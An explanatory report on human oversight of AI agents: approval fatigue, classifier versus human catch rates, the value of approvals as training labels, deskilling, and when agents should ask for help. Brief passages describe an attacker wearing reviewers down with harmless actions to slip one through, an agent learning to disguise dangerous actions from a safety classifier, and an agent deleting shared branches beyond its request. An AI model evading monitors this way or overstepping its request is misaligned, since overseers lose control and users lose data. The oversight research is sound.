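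People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people distinguished targets from other items just as well when targets were rare, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one.

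Signal detection theory describes this with two numbers. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell bad actions from good ones, and the criterion, $k$, measures how much evidence the person needs before refusing:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{share of bad actions refused} &= \Phi(d'/2 - k)\\
\text{share of good actions refused} &= \Phi(-d'/2 - k)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $d'$ is 2 and $k$ is 0, the person refuses 84% of bad actions and 16% of good ones. If $k$ rises to 1, these figures fall to 50% and 2%. The person then misses three times as many bad actions, even though their ability to recognise them has not changed.

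Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. They also found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when told after every item whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated. Participants in these experiments searched pictures, so the effect may be larger or smaller for people who read commands or invoices.

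### One dangerous command

Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that measured how often overseers catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, in which they approved or refused an agent's requests to run commands in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

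Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

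The testers and the classifier would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could block a command alone. The testers added almost nothing to the automatic check. They caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Oversight fatigue may explain this decline, but it can account for only a small part of the misses. If testers had kept refusing 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed 874. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

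The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. But they may also have been more careful because they knew somebody was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake has harmed them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtler ones more often.

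Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The experiment shows how little an approval can mean, but 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate for a clerk who is accountable for the money.

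### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

The same Claude Code users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Although this contrast suggests that they read plans more carefully, most commands are harmless, so even a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they want. The 97% approval rate is therefore weaker evidence of careless approval than the experiment is.

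Many commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. Most of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Other approval prompts don't give the overseer enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any command, so even a rested and sceptical overseer can't judge the script from the prompt alone.

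In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure. If developers take the approvals as a sign of trust, they could give the agent a standing permission that the user never intended.

### More freedom and more interruptions

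In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach could well be better supervision, because someone who watches the whole task may notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which no single command would reveal. It also avoids dozens of prompts that people may stop reading.

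Other explanations are less flattering. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more help. New users may approve each action only because that was the default setting. The technology news site The Decoder interprets the same figures as a large increase in freedom with only a small increase in intervention. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user changed the requirements. About a third supplied missing context or corrections. If that share is the same for all users, such interruptions rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns.

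The study didn't measure what share of the agent's errors either group caught, so it doesn't show whether experienced users supervise better. Some evidence suggests that the agent simply needed less help. Among Anthropic's staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people also seem to supervise less when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

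Watching and interrupting works best when a mistake is easy to see and undo. Programmers can run the code and restore an earlier version, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made by its customers' agents were irreversible. But if an invoice agent sends money within seconds, the clerk can't interrupt in time, so she needs to approve at least the unusual payments beforehand.

For training, a session without manual approval yields few labels besides the interruptions, because a silent user may have been making coffee.

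### Twice the output, with fewer comments

Code review is a useful comparison because reviewers examine finished work and their comments show whether they engaged with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

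The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed accordingly:

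| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed automatically | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

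Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier work didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. The silent approvals may therefore have been justified, or the automatic reviews may have caught what people missed. There is also some evidence that reviewers weren't simply neglecting AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to pass review.

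But a reversal happens only after somebody discovers a problem and decides to undo the change. If 2% of changes are bad and people discover and reverse half of them, the reversal rate is 1%. The rate stays at 1% if the share of bad changes doubles to 4% but people discover and reverse only a quarter of them. He et al. see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on faults that nobody reversed, on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

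Review has also become thinner outside this company, which had unlimited AI budgets and an unusual enthusiasm for the technology. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. Comments on other pull requests also fell, to 46% of the early 2024 rate.

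### What an approval is worth as a label

Let $b$ be the share of an agent's actions that are bad, $c$ the catch rate, and $f$ the share of good actions that the overseer refuses. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approved}) &= \frac{b(1-c)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)}\\[4pt]
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{refused}) &= \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}
\end{aligned}
$$

Take 100,000 actions, of which 2% are bad. Let overseers catch 13.6% of the bad ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, and assume that they refuse 1% of the good ones:

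| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 97,020 | 980 | 98,000 |
| Bad actions | 1,728 | 272 | 2,000 |
| Share that is bad | 1.75% | 21.7% | 2% |

An action was 2% likely to be bad before review and still 1.75% likely to be bad after approval. Developers who fine-tune the agent on approved actions are training it on nearly everything it did, including 86% of its errors. A refusal is much more informative, because a refused action was about 11 times as likely to be bad as one not yet reviewed. Even so, almost four in five refused actions were good.

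The figure for approvals hardly depends on the assumed 1%, but the figure for refusals does. If overseers refused 0.1% of good actions, about 74% of the refused actions would be bad. At 3%, it would be about 8%. The catch rate matters for both:

| Catch rate, with 1% of good actions refused | Bad among approved | Bad among refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 1.92% | 9% |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.75% | 22% |
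| 80% (an invented careful overseer) | 0.41% | 62% |

Noisy labels can still train an agent in the right direction. If an approval gives a reward of +1 and a refusal gives −1, good actions average 0.98 and bad actions average 0.73. The gap is 0.25, compared with 2 for perfect labels, so the agent would need many more records to learn the difference.

This works only if overseers refuse every kind of error more often than they refuse good work. Suppose their screen doesn't show the account number, so they never notice payments to outdated accounts. Those payments get an average score of 1.00, while good payments get 0.98 because overseers refuse a few of them, so training favours the error.

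The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on which actions are bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 possible actions of a coding agent, first as a cautious reviewer, then as a pragmatic one and a strict one. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one considered only 45 safe. People may agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but some refusals that look like mistakes probably reflect a lower tolerance for risk.

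### Asking less often

If too many prompts tire overseers, one remedy is to ask only about the actions that matter. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. When that number was 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of the actions let only 42% through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived.

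Turan points out that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of bad actions even at the start. If shorter sessions had kept them at that rate, the labels would barely have improved, with bad actions making up 1.68% of the approved ones instead of 1.75%.

Fewer prompts could help more by making bad actions a larger share of what people see. Suppose a filter lets 90% of the good actions through without asking and sends everything else to the overseer. She then sees 11,800 actions instead of 100,000, and 17% of them are bad instead of 2%. The research on rare targets suggests that she would refuse more readily. Developers would lose the other 88,200 human labels, but most of those would have been approvals that carried little information. A more serious loss would be information about bad actions that the filter lets through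 by mistake.

Fewer prompts also make it harder for attackers to deliberately tire reviewers until they approve something harmful, a risk the Singapore Consensus warns about. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked for approval on 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked for approval on 26%. With enough harmless actions, the attack eventually worked in both cases.

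The remaining prompts can also collect more than a yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that they show which resources an action would use and whether the user could undo it. It also suggests letting users distinguish between "you may not read my password file" and "do not attempt anything that needs my password". Developers could then tell from a refusal whether the agent chose a bad method or a forbidden goal. Amazon's agent platform has an option that lets the user change an action's details before it runs, which produces an edit instead of a bare approval.

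### Reviewing whole plans

With a plan, the overseer makes one decision instead of dozens. In Claude Code, users reject 39 of every 100 plans but only three of every 100 prompts. Plans therefore give developers more evidence of what users don't want from the same number of decisions, and users who reject a plan often explain what to change.

An approved plan may not show the dangerous step. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine. Similarly, a clerk could sensibly approve a plan to pay every invoice that matches its purchase order, and the agent would still pay for the crushed cartons.

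Developers should treat approval of a plan as a label for the plan, not for every action that follows. They also get far fewer labels per task than if people approved each action, and they need other signals, such as edits and later complaints, to judge how the agent carried out the plan. Reviewing plans works well alongside separate approval for irreversible steps.

### Letting a classifier decide

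Automatic screening doesn't suffer from fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor cite fatigue as a reason for their company's automatic review, because people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Anthropic's classifier also sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the agent can't use explanations to get an action approved.

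Results from real sessions also favour the classifier, though less clearly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode, and they may use manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review important changes to live systems.

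The classifier's decisions would be much cleaner labels than the testers'. If 2% of actions were bad, its 17% miss rate and 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks would mean that 0.35% of the actions it allowed were bad, compared with 81% of those it blocked. However, "bad" here means dangerous or unauthorised. The classifier doesn't judge whether code works or a payment is correct, and it doesn't check ordinary edits to files inside the project.

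Training the agent directly on these decisions would also risk reward hacking. The agent could learn to avoid dangerous actions, but it could equally learn to make them look like actions the classifier allows. Developers would need people to check which it had learned, and they would have fewer human decisions to learn from, because auto mode asks the user only when the agent can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row.

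Anthropic's own staff now also use auto mode by default, so they have fewer chances to add test cases by refusing an action. Anthropic can make up for some of the lost refusals by reviewing sessions afterwards or planting known errors, but it will have to pay for checks that its employees used to make as part of their normal work.

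## Does supervising agents weaken the skill it requires?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, describes the irony that operators lose practice as machines take over their work. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators, including taking over when something goes wrong, which is harder than normal operation. After months of watching, an operator who was once an expert may have only a beginner's skill when they need to take over.

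Practice also builds understanding in the first place. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this.

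An invoice agent could cause similar losses of skill and knowledge. An experienced clerk may get worse at spotting a wrong tax code, and a new clerk who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may never learn how. Both may also learn less about the suppliers, such as which one tends to bill twice for the same delivery. Bainbridge reasoned from general findings about memory and skill, so her paper doesn't show how large any of these losses would be.

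### Experienced doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics then used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

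*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table allows comparisons within each row but not between the two countries:

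| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than before it arrived. That difference could be chance, but the rate should have risen if the AI helped and nothing else changed, so something else may have lowered both later rates. The number of examinations nearly doubled, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that other differences between the patients probably remain, and that the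 study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking.

The decline may also reflect effort rather than skill. The Polish doctors still did almost half of these examinations without AI, so they were getting plenty of practice during the three months in which their skill supposedly faded. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to the AI's help. An experiment with 354 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also suggests this. One group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that would give them the answer. When the assistant was removed without warning, they did worse on three more problems than people who had never had it, and were less persistent. People are unlikely to forget fractions over 12 problems, so the group had probably missed the warm-up of solving problems themselves or become less willing to try.

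The Norwegian trial is not strong evidence against deskilling either. Within its margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate could have fallen to roughly 23% or risen to roughly 31%. AI didn't raise their detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. About 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors.

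Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help a company with an invoice agent much, because the company will seldom remove the agent. Its clerks, like the Polish doctors, will have to step in while they are used to relying on AI.

### Programmers who never learn the tool

The evidence on beginners is stronger because researchers could assign access to AI at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is a large part of an overseer's job.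 The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves, which is probably how they learned. The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up later.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Approach | People | Quiz score | Time |
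|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people in the last three rows learned about as much as those without AI, or more, and most of them needed only a few minutes longer than the fastest group. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked good questions may already have been better learners.

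Larger data sets also suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. Those who had qualified for elite contests were an exception, perhaps because they used AI to supplement practice, not replace it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also reports that in controlled experiments, AI often improves people's immediate results but leaves their later unaided performance unchanged or worse, though the outcome varies a lot with the design of the interaction.

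Training with AI can also improve doctors' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but no lasting benefit remained after adjustment for differences between patients.

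### What overseers know about the work

Shen and Tamkin studied programmers who used a chat assistant. The researchers expected agents to cause a larger loss of skill, because people who use an agent don't have to think as hard about what to ask.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the closest test so far, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. A random half worked with an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each edit. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

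The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. They then did much worse than the chatbot group, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on 12 questions about their own code that they answered from memory. Finally, everyone had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, former agent users tended to do worse.

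Students who reviewed edits more carefully also showed better understanding. Those who accepted edits file by file got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who typed the next prompt and let the edits through. But the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. One student rarely reviewed the code despite believing that skipping review would be "detrimental in the long run".

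Background knowledge clearly affected how well students understood the agent's code, but not how good the first version was. An employer who looks only at finished work therefore can't tell which overseers understand the code.

This experiment measures knowledge of one small program after a single session. It doesn't show that the students lost any general skill, and people who have to maintain their code for years may read it more carefully. Longer studies of overseers are missing, so nobody yet knows whether a year of supervising agents makes an experienced programmer worse at supervising them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which describes how developers supervise coding agents, leaves the long-term effects on their skills to future work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for six months and notes that little earlier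 research had tracked the same people for that long.

### Which skills still matter?

Deskilling is a problem only if overseers still need the skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests or saved work. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for the other groups.

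The expertise that mattered was mostly knowledge of the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell the agent exactly which rules a script must follow and notice when it mishandles a special case at the end of the month. By this measure, a clerk can safely forget how to work the old payment software as long as she remembers the tax rules.

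Most of the benefit came from being competent rather than outstanding. If the same holds for one person over time, an expert who loses a little skill would lose little of that benefit, while a newcomer who never gets past the novice stage would miss much of it. However, the study compares different people, and the model rated their expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. Passing tests is also a coarse measure of success, because tests often miss subtle errors, and experts may have a larger advantage in noticing those.

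### From weaker overseers to poorer data

Subtle errors are also where a loss of skill would do most damage to training. Suppose an invoice agent makes 100 errors, of which 60 are obvious, such as a wrong sum, and 40 are subtle, such as a wrong tax code. With invented catch rates, the log might look like this:

| | Obvious errors corrected | Subtle errors corrected | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
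| Practised clerk | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 22 |
| Clerk out of practice | 51 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 43 |

The second clerk makes about a quarter fewer corrections than the first overall, but three quarters fewer corrections of subtle errors. Training on her log would mostly remove the obvious errors. If the next version of the agent makes 10 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones, she will catch about 14 of the 45. Her catch rate falls from 57% to 31% even though her skill hasn't changed, because most of the remaining errors are subtle ones, which she usually misses.

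Her corrections may also be worse, for example if she replaces a wrong tax code with another wrong one.

Developers usually keep their earlier data, so practised clerks' corrections will keep helping for a while. The agent would then depend on skills that people acquired before it arrived, much like the first automated plants Bainbridge described. But old records don't cover new tax rules or new kinds of mistakes by later versions of the agent.

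No study seems to have observed this whole chain. Studies by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues show that people who use AI can learn less and understand less of what it produces. In Anthropic's session data, weaker expertise is linked to worse results, though not to worse corrections. Other experiments show that poor data can damage a model, as when Kongsilp's shopping agents collapsed after training on failed attempts. Nobody has shown that people who supervise an agent for months write worse corrections, or that the next version is worse as a result. Training on data that don't depend on the overseer's skill, such as a supplier's complaint about a missing payment, could also keep the next version from getting worse.

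*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial that could settle the first half of the question. Researchers would give teams an automatic checking tool at different times, in random order, and regularly test them without it. At any date, some teams would have used the tool for longer than others, so researchers could separate its effect from changes in the work over time. They could also assign extra practice at random to see whether it prevents a decline. To answer the second half, they would have to train copies of the same agent on corrections from practised and unpractised teams and compare the results.

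### Keeping overseers in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that rules for nuclear reactors already require practice and periodic tests. For a clerk, practice might take little extra time. If checking a proposal takes her one minute and preparing a payment by hand takes four, doing five invoices a day by hand adds 15 minutes. If the agent drafts the same payments without showing her, any differences between its drafts and hers may also be useful for training.

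There is little evidence that this works for AI. The Polish doctors did almost half their examinations unaided and still found fewer adenomas. If the cause was lower effort, more unaided work alone might not help. People may also skip the unaided work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second despite stricter instructions. An employer would probably have to switch the agent off for these tasks rather than rely on a rule.

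Another remedy is to have overseers decide, or explain what they expect, before they see the agent's answer. If a clerk must first enter the sum she would pay, she has to open the invoice, so she practises and gets to know the supplier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think before they accept a machine's advice, as one remedy for doctors. Balepur and colleagues offer some indirect support, finding that students who translated the requirements into technical instructions for the agent later got 74% of the questions about their code right, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in, although both groups had similar background knowledge. That comparison involves only a few students, who chose how to write their prompts. Deciding first on every invoice would also use up most of the time the agent saves,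 so it makes most sense for new clerks and for a sample of cases.

Developers can also change the agent. *Agents That Teach* (2026) argues that coding agents should restore the learning that programmers used to get from searching for solutions. Explanations alone may not achieve this. In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who asked for explanations did well, but the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the code understood it no better than the other students. Shorter code with fewer comments was associated with better understanding, which suggests that agents could help by writing less.

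Overseers may not want such help. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study knew that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it, and one student called the chatbot "totally useless". Employers who want skilled overseers will therefore have to set aside working time for practice, and more of it as the agent improves. If an agent makes one serious mistake a month, its overseer can learn from at most 12 a year, and would have to practise on old invoices with known errors to see more.

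## Which work should people check, and how can they tell that the agent is improving?

An overseer who checks everything a good agent does spends nearly all her time on correct work. She can instead check only part of it, but then she, the agent or another program has to choose which part. The choice also affects what developers can learn from the log, because people find errors immediately only in the work they check.

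### When an agent should ask

With HG-DAgger, a person watches the whole task and decides when to take over, which is impractical for someone who supervises several agents or has other work to do. In robot-gated methods, the agent decides when to call the person. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, gave a robot two reasons to call:

- Novelty: the robot has not learned what to do in this situation. To measure this, they trained several copies of the policy on different samples of the expert's actions. The more the copies disagree about what to do, the more novel the situation.
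- Risk: the robot is likely to fail. A second model estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from here, and the risk is one minus this probability.

A situation can be risky without being novel. A robot that feeds people has moved a fork towards a mouth many times, but the movement still leaves little room for error. For an invoice agent, an invoice from a supplier in a new country would be novel, while a familiar kind of invoice that it often gets wrong would be risky.

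The supervisor chooses how often the robot may call for help, for example in 5% of steps. Software then sets each threshold so that 5% of past situations exceed it. The robot calls when a situation exceeds either threshold, so it can end up calling in more than 5% of steps.

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of calls, $L$ the time lost in switching to the robot's task and back, and $I$ the length of each intervention. If a clerk loses three minutes whenever an agent interrupts her and needs one minute to answer, ten separate questions cost her 40 minutes. The same ten questions in one batch cost 13. ThriftyDAgger similarly favours a few long interventions over many short ones, by returning control only when the risk is well below the level that triggers a call.

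Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Their own performance was 58% higher than with the next best method, and the robots' performance was 80% higher.

### Predicting when a person would step in

Disagreement between copies of a policy is an imperfect warning sign, because the copies can all make the same mistake. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the car ahead suddenly turned. The driver would have stepped in, but the copies disagreed too little to trigger a call for help. Later, their disagreement triggered a call on a curve the agent had already mastered.

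Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead predicts when the expert would step in:

1. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over when the agent's action differs too much from their own.
2. A model learns to score actions. Its target is −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for actions by the current agent that differ too much from the expert's.
3. Training also raises the scores of earlier steps that lead to such actions, so that the agent can ask before it makes the mistake.
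4. From then on, the agent calls the expert when its next action scores higher than 95% of the actions it would take in situations it has already met.

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time in a driving simulator and tested the trained agents on new roads:

| Method | Who decides when the expert drives | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody: the expert always drives | 33% |
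| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 58% |
| AIM | Agent | 82% |

The expert succeeded in 84% of drives. In a simple maze, AIM reached 63% with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000. Without the third step, AIM did much worse in the driving test (57%), so the early warning seems to matter.

However, the experts were trained neural networks, not people. They also took over by the same rule that AIM uses to label actions, so the behaviour AIM had to predict fitted its assumptions exactly.

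People are harder to predict. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict interventions, using their recordings of people working with a web agent. In the test data, people intervened at about one step in seven, so a model that always predicts "no intervention" is right 85.3% of the time. The best of their models had the same accuracy but was more useful, because it correctly predicted some of the interventions. Guo and colleagues left out people who never intervened, since their recordings contain no interventions to predict.

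The researchers then had the agent predict when the person would step in and ask for help only at those points. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original. Only four of the 16 had used both versions, so some of the difference may be due to the change in raters.

Even a model that perfectly predicts when the clerk would step in can't show when the agent is wrong. If she never notices payments to outdated accounts, the agent will learn that it doesn't need to ask about them. Developers can avoid this problem by training a model to predict risk from data on outcomes, such as whether the money arrived, instead of data on her interventions.

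### Letting another model step in

A second model can take over some of the interventions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress. The model then finds a similar situation in its records of past interventions and steers the robot towards a good position that was reached afterwards. Over five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of the training steps instead of 34.3%, and its average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Each method had 100 test runs, so the improvement in success rate could be due to chance. In a later comparison with partly different tasks, the two methods had the same success rate.

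That comparison comes from *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which reduced human control further, to 0.77% of training steps, with a success rate of 89.67%. But the robot had help in 56% of all steps, nearly always from programs that steered it back to a demonstrated path or carried out a prepared plan. The low figure for human control therefore shows that little work was left for people, even though the robot still needed a lot of help.

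UniIntervene++ regularly withholds automatic help for a while to check whether the robot can make progress alone. After several successes, it makes these periods longer. On one task, the robot's own policy controlled 36% of the steps early in training and 91% at the end, as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%.

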